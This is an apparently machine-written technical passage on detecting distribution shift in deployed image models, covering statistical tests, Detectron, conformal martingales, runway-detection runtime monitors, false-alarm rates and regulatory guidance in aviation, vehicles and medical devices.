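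The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test examines one feature at a time. For each value $v$, it finds the share of images in each set whose feature is at or below $v$, and its statistic is the widest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_v \left| F_{\text{old}}(v) - F_{\text{new}}(v) \right|.$$

Suppose 30% of old images and 45% of new ones have a softmax value below 0.1 for "dog", and the gap is no larger at any other cutoff. Then $D$ is 0.15. With 200 images in each set, the threshold for $\alpha = 0.05$ is about 0.136, so the test raises an alarm.

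A classifier with ten classes needs ten such tests, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005 here. The threshold then rises to 0.173, so a gap of 0.15 no longer triggers an alarm. With 400 images in each set, the threshold falls to 0.122 and the same gap triggers an alarm again.

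Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together, so it can detect a changed relationship between two features that each look normal on their own. It measures the similarity of two images by $\kappa(a, b) = e^{-\lVert a - b \rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical feature lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}(\text{old}, \text{old}) + \overline{\kappa}(\text{new}, \text{new}) - 2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{old}, \text{new}),$$

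where each $\overline{\kappa}$ is an average over pairs of different images. If the average similarity is 0.60 among old images, 0.58 among new ones and 0.50 between the sets, the statistic is 0.18. To get a p-value, a program repeatedly shuffles the "old" and "new" labels and recalculates the statistic. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give at least 0.18, the p-value is about 0.012.

A third method, like the proxy A-distance described earlier, trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones. It uses half of each set for training and the other half for testing. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points on 200 test images, so 60% would be nearly three standard deviations above chance. Staff can also inspect the images that the classifier most confidently labels new.

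### An early comparison of the tests

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested these methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered test images with noise, rotation, shifting, zooming or adversarial changes, or removed images of one class. They varied the share of images affected and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 test images. The table shows the percentage of these changes that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

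| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax values, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | Not run |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Classifier of old and new images | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The deployed classifier's softmax values worked best overall, which is convenient because the classifier already produces them. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly with few images, since it could train on only half of them.

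Of the changes tested, Gaussian noise is the most like a change of sensor. Using softmax values, the test detected strong noise (a standard deviation of 100) in 63% of trials with 100 images and in every trial with 10,000. With 10,000 images, it detected noise with a standard deviation of 10 in only 37% of trials, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in 10%, not far above the 5% expected by chance. These trials include some in which only a tenth of the images were noisy. A test on noise estimates from flat parts of the image might detect such a change sooner, although a change that does not affect the softmax values may also do little harm to the classifier's performance.

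A shift takes more images to detect when it affects only some of them. With 100 images, the softmax test detected 64% of shifts when every image was affected but 25% when one in ten was, averaged over all kinds of shift. A hospital that replaces one of ten scanners would therefore do better to test each scanner's images separately.

Some alarms were correct but unimportant. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits differed significantly, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. In another dataset, Rabanser and colleagues put photographs of objects taken from one range of angles in the old set and photographs from the remaining angles in the new one. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same criticism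 of input tests in general, because they do not take the model's performance into account.

### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron to find only shifts that may make a model generalise worse. It trains a second model $g$ to answer correctly on the training data while disagreeing with the deployed model $f$ on the new batch. In simplified form, training minimises

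$$L(g) = L_{\text{train}}(g) + \lambda\, L_{\text{agree}}(g, f),$$

where the first term penalises errors on training images and the second penalises agreement with $f$ on new ones. A small $\lambda$ gives priority to the training images.

If the new scans closely resemble the training scans, a model that does well on the training scans has little freedom to give different answers on the new ones. If the new scanner's images fall in a region that the training data don't cover, $g$ can change its answers there without making more errors on the training scans. Two models that fit the training data equally well then contradict each other on the new scans, and at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

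A flexible network can also change some answers on familiar images, so Detectron repeats the procedure on held-out familiar batches of the same size. If $g$ changes at most 3 of 20 answers in 95% of familiar batches but changes 9 of 20 on the new batch, the test raises an alarm.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on batches of 10, 20 and 50 samples, including tissue slides from different hospitals. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) chose Detectron over older tests because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 samples.

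Disagreement shows that the training data are consistent with more than one answer, but the deployed model's answer may still be correct. Like an ensemble, the test can also miss a harmful shift if every accurate model has learned the same false cue. Detectron needs the original training data, a newly trained model for each batch, and many models for calibration. A later disagreement-based monitor, D3M, needs no training data once it is in use. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), which introduced D3M, reports that the monitor's detection rate varies more between runs, so the monitor needs more careful tuning.

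### Monitoring a continuous stream

A clinic that runs a two-sample test at the 5% level on a fresh batch every day has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days if nothing changes. A conformal martingale limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use, however long.

The method first ranks each new image against a calibration set of familiar images. If a higher score means more unfamiliar, the conformal p-value is the share of calibration images that score at least as high as the new one. For example, if 20 of 2,000 calibration images do, $p$ is 0.01. For familiar images, these p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

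The monitor then bets that the p-values will be small. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by $f(p)$ after each image, where $f$ may be any non-negative function that never rises with $p$ and whose average between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One choice is

$$f(p) = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

A p-value of 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. The average multiplier for evenly spread p-values is exactly 1, so no one can expect to profit while the images stay familiar. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the resulting guarantee. If $M_t$ is the capital after $t$ images, then

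$$P\left(M_t \geq 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\right) \leq \alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row would increase the capital from 1 to 39.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the images is equally likely. Shuffled scans from unrelated patients may be close to exchangeable, but consecutive video frames aren't. If one frame has a high score because of an unusual building, the next twenty probably will too, and the capital grows as if each frame were new evidence.

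Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied martingales to a simulated emergency-braking system. Its camera network had learned to estimate distances in light rain. They ran 200 drives, 92 of which included heavier rain than the training images. One detector measured how far each frame's features lay from the centre of the training images and calculated the martingale over only the last 5 to 20 frames. The other used an autoencoder to generate 5 to 20 versions of each frame, calculated a p-value for each version and accumulated the evidence over time.

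Depending on the settings, the detectors raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of the 108 ordinary drives and missed none of the 92 others. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second. A car travelling at 97 km/h, the speed in one of the drives, covers 16 to 28 metres in that time. The first detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame, but the second took 75 milliseconds with 20 versions, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

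Neither detector has the martingale's guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that p-values within the short window may not be independent, and they chose the thresholds by searching for an acceptable delay. The versions of a single frame also share its unusual features. In one ordinary drive, the second detector's score rose because the autoencoder reproduced a speed-limit sign badly.

Overlapping data can undermine the guarantee against false alarms. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured forecasting models' errors over windows of 96 time steps, with consecutive windows sharing 95 steps. In a simulation with no change to detect, the martingale crossed its alarm threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 when each measurement used fresh data. Using only every 96th measurement restored the guarantee in the simplest case. The study used time series,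 not images, but scores averaged over a sliding window of video frames overlap in the same way.

Han and colleagues also found that continued adaptation could prevent a model's own monitor from detecting a lasting change, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. The frozen copy recommended earlier for test-time adaptation also helps detect lasting changes.

### Fixed references and late changes

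Many conformal martingales add each new image to the reference set used to rank later ones. If every image from a new scanner scores higher than all 1,000 old images, the first has a p-value close to 0. After 1,000 images from that scanner, they make up half the reference set, and p-values range from 0 to 0.5. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses a fixed reference set to prevent this increase.

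If the scores in a fixed reference set happen to be unusually low, every later image will look slightly unfamiliar, and the capital may grow even though the sensor hasn't changed. Predictive rank martingales avoid this by calculating the exact probability of each possible rank given all the earlier ranks, so chance errors in the reference set don't make the bets unfair.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use a penalty instead. Let $r$ be the share of reference scores at or below the new score. After each image, their monitor multiplies its capital by

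$$1 + c\left[\eta\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the size and direction of the bet, $\epsilon$ is the possible error in the reference ranks and $c$ is a constant that keeps the result from falling below 0. A bet pays on average only if the mean of $r$ differs from ½ by more than $\epsilon$.

That protection makes small shifts harder to detect. In the first example, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises the mean of $r$ to 0.556. With 400 reference images, the simplest formula for $\epsilon$ gives 0.068 at 95% confidence, so no fixed bet would make the capital grow steadily. With 1,000 reference images, the formula gives 0.043, and the best fixed bet would need about 3,000 images to reach a capital of 20. A single test on a planned batch of 400 images can detect the same shift, but it doesn't protect against repeated testing.

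Detection also takes longer when the change comes late, because betting on ordinary images usually reduces the capital. With $f(p) = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$, typical capital shrinks by about 18% per ordinary image. After 4,000 ordinary images, it would take about 850 images with p-values of 0.04 to recover the loss and raise the capital to 20.

Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the starting capital among bettors who begin at different times. Each keeps its share in cash until it starts betting, so a bettor who begins just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, which preserves the guarantee. The bettor who begins at image 4,001 receives about 1/400,000 of the capital, and with the multiplier of 2.5 it would need 18 images to turn that share into 20.

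They tested the method on ImageNet photographs followed by photographs with the most severe software corruptions, using the entropy of a classifier's predictions as the score. With 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean images, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier martingale that also used a fixed reference set. The earlier method was faster when the change came after 125 images, because it placed no bets at first. A modest change of camera would probably take longer to detect than these severe corruptions.

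### Three monitoring tools on aerial images

Developers can run many of these tests with free software. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three libraries with drones in mind. Alibi-Detect and NannyML test windows of images, while PyTorch-OOD scores images one at a time. The images came from public collections of aerial scenes, not from drone flights.

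The researchers trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others, keeping only the shared classes. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell less, from 98.8% to 91.5% and from 97.9% to 93.3%.

The window tests used 16, 32 or 64 images and generally detected the shift more often with larger windows. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two distributions instead of taking the widest one, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger-distance method rarely detected the shift in small windows. The researchers report detection rates only for shifted windows. A test that raised an alarm on every window would score 100%, so these rates don't show which test is best.

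The table gives the PyTorch-OOD results for ResNet-18 on the harder collection, with the computing time per image.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.724 | 83.0 | 0.25 |
| Largest logit | 0.726 | 83.4 | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.773 | 85.4 | 3.71 |
| NCI | 0.726 | 88.0 | 0.67 |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 83.9 | 0.69 |
| ASH | 0.713 | 84.5 | 0.99 |

All six scores separate single images poorly, but the same scores could work well when averaged over a window of images. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.724 would correspond to a shift of 0.84 standard deviations. The average score of 16 independent images would then give a z-value of 3.4.

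Speed depended on the software as well as the method. Alibi-Detect ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test faster than NannyML did, and its MMD test, which ran on a graphics processor, was faster than the tests that ran on the main processor. Almansour and Tonguz timed the detector's computation on a data-centre graphics card, but not running the classifier or waiting for the window to fill. The largest window holds 64 images, so filling it takes 64 seconds for a drone that analyses one image a second and more than ten hours for a clinic that takes a scan every ten minutes.

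### Finding the cause of an alarm

If the test's assumptions hold, an alarm shows that recent images differ from the reference images. A new scanner could cause the difference, but so could an influx of older patients, a seasonal disease or a camera moved to another street. The cause matters because, as in the earlier harmonisation example, a correction for a change of scanner can fail if the mix of patients has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a method that sorts detected shifts into changes in disease prevalence, changes in the images and mixtures of the two. Even when the method correctly identifies a change in the images, it doesn't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient group, since both can alter how images look.

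Additional measurements can narrow the possibilities:

| Cause | Images of a fixed test object | Images of patients with the same confirmed diagnosis | Share of each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or ageing sensor | Change | Change | Stays the same |
| Disease becomes more common | Stay the same | Stay the same | Changes |
| Older patients, same mix of diseases | Stay the same | May change | Stays the same |

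A test object, such as a colour chart or a plastic model of tissue, shouldn't change in appearance, so imaging it tests the device alone. It won't reveal a change in how staff position patients. The other two columns require confirmed diagnoses, which may arrive months after the scan.

When labels are available, a monitor can automatically distinguish some causes of a shift. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) splits a martingale into two factors. The first is based on comparing each example only with earlier examples that have the same label, and the second uses only the sequence of labels. A sensor change should increase the first factor, while a rise in prevalence should increase the second.

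None of the unlabelled tests measures accuracy. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on a simulated self-driving car with misleading lines painted on the road. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69. But when Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated changes in the mix of classes that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), most conformal martingales missed them. If such a change is already present at the first image, the stream is exchangeable from the start, so a martingale without an outside reference set cannot detect it.

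Checking accuracy requires labels, though often not many. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. This quickly shows whether the model fails on the most altered images, but it can exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate. If a model's error rate has risen from 5% to 15%, a random sample of 100 new scans will contain about 15 errors instead of 5, a difference of more than four standard deviations. A rise from 5% to 7% adds only two errors on average, so a hospital would need a much larger sample to distinguish it from chance.

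## Monitors in aircraft, vehicles and medical devices

A landing aircraft or a moving car has to act on the image it has, whereas a hospital can wait for a batch of scans before deciding that something has changed. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks each input or prediction while the model runs and can reject it. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of runtime monitor on the task of locating the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They counted the errors each monitor caught and the correct predictions it rejected.

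### What each kind of monitor checks

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers specified. For a landing system, these might include the aircraft's position, its angle to the runway and the weather. The monitor usually gets this information from other instruments, such as satellite navigation and motion sensors, and compares each reading with a written limit. Engineers can verify such rules and regulators can certify them. But a monitor that checks only position won't detect a scratched lens or a replacement camera, because neither changes the aircraft's position.

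An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues reserve the name for monitors that use only the input and any data recorded with it. Features and logits depend on both the image and the network's interpretation of it, so an unusual value could come from either. By this definition, a brightness check is an OOD monitor, but most of the scores described earlier, including MSP, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, are not.

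Dario and colleagues class those scores as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors, which detect signs that the model has made a mistake. An OMS monitor can also measure disagreement between models or check whether successive predictions are consistent. If the predicted runway jumps halfway across the picture between two frames, at least one prediction is probably wrong, even if both images look normal. The researchers judge these monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, the error rule in the dispute over what a monitor should flag.

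The monitors run in sequence. The ODD and OOD monitors check an image before the model processes it, and the OMS monitor checks the result. An approach that is too steep violates the ODD, and a new camera produces unfamiliar images even on a correct approach. The model may still misread an image that passes both checks.

This division of labour assumes that the training data come from within the ODD, as safety authorities recommend, but in practice some may fall outside it. The researchers found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) in LARD, a public collection of runway images, met the limits they had set for a landing.

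### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Every image falls into one of four groups, because the model is right or wrong and the monitor accepts or rejects the result. With $n$ images in total, the three measures are

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}, \qquad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}.$$

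The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and a monitor rejects 12 of those errors and 8 correct answers. The safety gain is 0.12, the residual hazard is 0.08 for the 8 errors the monitor missed, and the availability cost is 0.08 for the 8 correct answers it rejected.

A monitor can lower the residual hazard by rejecting more images, and the hazard reaches 0 if the monitor rejects them all. One way to allow for this is to compare the monitor with one that rejects the same number of images at random. In the example, rejecting 20 images at random would catch about 4 errors and leave a hazard of 0.16. The real monitor leaves 0.08, so it picks out errors better than random selection would. Another way is to calculate the error rate among accepted images, which falls from 20% without the monitor to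 10% (8 of 80) with it.

### Runway detection on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They kept another 1,458 images of five other runways for validation, so nearly identical views of one runway could not appear in both sets.

The ODD monitor checked six quantities. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 km), on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the centreline, with its roll, pitch and yaw inside set limits. The full ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the images came with no record of the weather.

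For the OOD monitor, the researchers measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and how many edges it contained. They fitted a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejected an image if any of its values fell in those extremes.

The OMS monitor used the logits of each runway the model detected. The researchers grouped the logits of correct detections in the training images and drew a box around each group. If one group's first logit ranges from 2 to 5 and its second from −1 to 1, a new detection with logits of 4 and 0 lies inside the box and one with 4 and 3 lies outside. The monitor rejected detections outside every box.

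The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 new runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines was at least 70% of the area they covered together. If a predicted outline matches the true one except for a sideways shift of a tenth of its width, the overlap is 90/110, or 82%, which passes, but a shift of a fifth gives 80/120, or 67%, which fails. An image with a missed runway or a false detection counted as wrong.

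The first three columns of figures below are the published results, and the last two follow from them.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
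| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. They also rejected 39% of the images the model had read correctly, or 0.311 of all images.

Most of the reduction came from rejecting many images, not from choosing the right ones. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have lowered the hazard to about 0.120. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, little better than the 20.2% without any monitor. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two lowered the hazard but didn't improve the error rate among accepted images.

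The OMS monitor was the most selective, as about 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain came close to the sum of their separate gains. The combined gain of 0.097 is also close to the 0.102 expected if the three monitors caught errors independently.

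These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce limits whether or not the model is right. About a fifth of the test images were outside the landing limits, and an aircraft that stayed within those limits would not trigger these rejections. But the model's error rate was 22% outside the limits and 20% inside, so being outside the limits barely predicted errors in this test.

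The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The model's recall, the share of runways it found, was 78.1%. With one runway per image, that implies errors in at least 21.9% of images, but the reported figure is 20.2%.

### Runway detection on degraded images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five software corruptions, each at three severities, to the same 2,212 images. The corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor could not detect them. The table gives six of the 15 combinations.

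| Corruption | Hazard without a monitor | Residual hazard, OOD | Availability cost, OOD | Residual hazard, OMS | Availability cost, OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
| Mild brightness change | 0.281 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.215 | 0.085 |
| Mild defocus blur | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.192 | 0.082 |
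| Medium frosted-glass blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Severe fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |

Under mild noise, the OOD monitor caught every error, but by rejecting 99.8% of the images, even though the model's output was correct for about two thirds of them. Under severe noise, the monitor rejected every image, which is more reasonable because the model was wrong 82% of the time.

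The same monitor hardly responded to frosted-glass blur. At medium severity, it rejected 19.4% of the images, compared with 19.1% with no corruption, even though the model's error rate nearly doubled. This kind of blur mostly shuffles nearby pixels, so it probably changes brightness, saturation and entropy very little. A monitor that relies on four simple properties can be far too sensitive to one kind of degradation and barely detect another.

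The OMS monitor did worst under severe noise, where it caught only 0.047 of the 0.816 hazard, or 6% of the errors, while rejecting 46% of the right answers. Randomly rejecting the same number of images would have caught more than twice as many errors. Dario and colleagues explain that an OMS monitor depends on the model it checks, so whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. Noise may also have hidden the runway so much that the model often detected nothing, which would leave no logits to compare with the boxes. If so, it would help for a system inside its ODD to reject any image in which the model finds no runway, because the ODD guarantees that one is visible.

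Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor to filter out clearly unfamiliar images and the OMS monitor for subtler cases. They accept the high rejection rate on corrupted images because these are fairly rare. That reasoning works for a passing patch of fog but not for a replacement camera, which affects every image. If the new camera were slightly noisier, this OOD monitor could shut the system down permanently even though the model still worked on most images.

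Images from a real camera might have the same effect, because all the training images were synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. The researchers left LARD's real footage out of the test to avoid adapting the model to it. A developer would have to set the limits again with images from the actual camera and check the model's accuracy on them. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

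### When almost every alarm is false

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms are false, as in the clinic example earlier. If a share $\pi$ of frames is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags a share $s$ of unfamiliar frames and $f$ of familiar ones, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In a million frames, it flags 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only about 2% of its 50,900 alarms are correct.

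Raising the sensitivity hardly helps. Even if the monitor flagged every unfamiliar frame, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, as the table shows for a sensitivity of 95% and a camera that records 20 frames a second.

| Familiar frames flagged | Alarms that are correct | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3,596 |
| 1% | 9% | 719 |
| 0.1% | 49% | 72 |
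| 0.01% | 90% | 7 |

An engineer might instead require three alarms in a row, since unfamiliar frames usually come in long runs. But successive frames look alike, so false alarms can also come in runs. If a false alarm on one frame is followed by another 90% of the time, three in a row have a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 4%, and only about 2% of the alarms are correct, as before. If the monitor's mistakes were independent from frame to frame, that probability would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. The monitor would still flag 86% of runs of three unfamiliar frames, and 87% of its alarms would be correct.

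After a change of camera, every frame is unfamiliar, so every alarm is correct. The share of frames flagged rises from about 5% to 95%, but a single alarm looks the same as it did before the change. The monitor should therefore also report its recent alarm rate, which amounts to a simple batch test.

### What the system does after an alarm

The simplest response is to discard the prediction and wait for the next image. During a short gap, a landing system can estimate its position from the last accepted position and its motion sensors, but the estimate gets worse with time, so the designer has to limit how long the system may rely on it. An airliner on approach typically flies at 70 metres a second, so it travels 700 metres in ten seconds without an accepted image.

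Such gaps may be common, because all the images from one approach share the same runway, light and camera. A monitor that rejects one of them for its brightness is likely to reject most of the others. If each image instead had an independent 40.8% chance of rejection, the rate in the first runway experiment, ten rejections in a row would happen only about once in 8,000 tries.

The person a monitor defers to needs the time and skill to decide, and preferably information from another source, such as a pilot's view out of the window. A driver who hasn't been watching the road may need several seconds to understand what is happening. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself, and that operators can trust a system too much or too little. Frequent false alarms encourage people to ignore the monitor. In a clinic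 with the same rates as the example above, 1,000 scans would produce about 51 alarms, and a specialist who spent five minutes on each would need more than four hours to find one unfamiliar scan.

The retinal study described earlier shows how deferral could work in medicine. On the unfamiliar Heidelberg scans, the model made wrong referrals for 54 of 116 patients, compared with 2 to 4 for each specialist. If the hospital had used a fixed rule that sent every scan from an unapproved make of machine to a specialist, the safety gain would have been 0.466 and the residual hazard 0. The availability cost would have been 0.534, because the model had read the other 62 scans correctly. The specialists' errors would have left a final error rate of 1.7% to 3.4%.

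This rule needs only a file header that names the machine, and it raises no false alarms on scans from approved machines. It requires 116 specialist readings, so it works best as a temporary measure while the developer retrains the model. In this case, retraining brought the model's errors down to the specialists' level. The researchers measured the specialists and the model separately and did not test the rule in a working clinic, so the figures don't account for delays, fatigue or the limited number of specialists.

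Switching to another sensor helps only if the same problem doesn't affect both. An identical camera with the same faulty software update will produce the same faulty images. Fog can degrade lidar as well as cameras. The backup also needs its own model, tested to a known accuracy. Traditional safety monitors often compare independent sources of information, but Dario and colleagues note that this is difficult for computer vision, where neural networks have no simple alternative. A hospital may be able to repeat a scan on its old machine, but repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

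When nothing else can do the task, the system has to enter a safe state. For an aircraft on approach, this usually means climbing away and trying again, but a second attempt will not help if the camera is still faulty. A car can stop if it has enough warning and a safe place to do so.

Cai and Koutsoukos's driving simulations, described earlier, give some idea of how much warning a car would get. At their slowest settings, the detectors took an average of 1.05 seconds to raise an alarm in heavy rain. A car at 97 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, and if it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 60 metres to stop. It could therefore still hit an obstacle that was less than about 90 metres away when the rain got heavier.

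The same experiments suggest that, at the highest false-alarm rate (2 in 108 ordinary drives), a car would stop needlessly about 19 times in 1,000 similar trips. In the test with misleading painted lines, about a third of the stops would have been unnecessary, because the car did not crash in 36 of the 105 drives. The simulations tested the alarms but not the stops, and a sudden stop in traffic has its own risks.

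### Aviation: guidance and proposed rules

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, already asks developers for monitors of this kind. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under objective EXP-05, an applicant for approval should design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution.

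Range and distribution need different checks because inputs can stay within the permitted range while their distribution changes. For example, the permitted brightness might run from 40 to 200, with most training images between 90 and 150. If every image from a flight then lies between 40 and 50, each image is within the limits, but the distribution has changed. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor with fixed limits checks the range, but detecting the change in distribution requires an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor or a batch test.

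Other objectives resemble OMS monitoring: an indication of confidence in the output (EXP-04), a check that outputs stay within performance limits (EXP-06), and a check that confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07). None of them sets a numerical limit on missed errors or false alarms, so an applicant has to propose and justify its own.

EASA also asks that the system start recording automatically, before or when it begins operating. The recordings should contain enough information to determine when a deviation happened, how severe it was and what inputs led to it. EASA gives the example of a developer checking them for inputs that have drifted from the original ODD assumptions. A developer could also use them to find a change in a camera that is too gradual to notice in a single flight.

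The concept paper is guidance, and EASA says it is not yet definitive or detailed, but it can still become binding on individual projects. In its AI Roadmap 2.0, EASA reports that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements set for a particular product that existing rules don't fully cover.

Two later documents were still proposals in September 2026. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), published in June and open for comment until 12 August, extends the paper to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Deferring an alarm to a person is much harder in such operations. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, according to EASA's summary. Unmanned Airspace's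 *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The AI Act is binding law. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. It affects aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation.

### Road vehicles: standards and a UN draft

ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that arise from the limits of a vehicle's functions, such as a camera that performs poorly in low sun, even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary unless a law, an approval authority or a contract requires them.

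Governments and manufacturers have also been commenting on a draft UN reference document for AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. Canada proposed clearer requirements for operational monitoring, in line with standards such as ISO 21448. It also wanted the document to cover the gradual weakening of safety processes and catastrophic forgetting, which can make a model worse on data from an old sensor after it is retrained for a new one.

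In June 2026, OICA and CLEPA (2026), which represent vehicle makers and parts suppliers, responded to the draft in comments titled *Artificial intelligence*. They proposed revising the paragraph on concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, and removing the paragraph on systematic differences in performance. As comments on a draft, they create no duty to monitor a vehicle's inputs.

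### Medical devices: approval and changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some medical AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), only a subset of health applications count as medical devices, and hospitals also use AI for financial and administrative work. The law requires clearance or approval for those devices. The FDA's guidance explains how to meet this requirement, but guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to FDA language quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

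The FDA guidance most relevant to a new scanner covers predetermined change control plans and was issued in final form in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe future changes to a device's AI software when it first applies for approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still require a new application.

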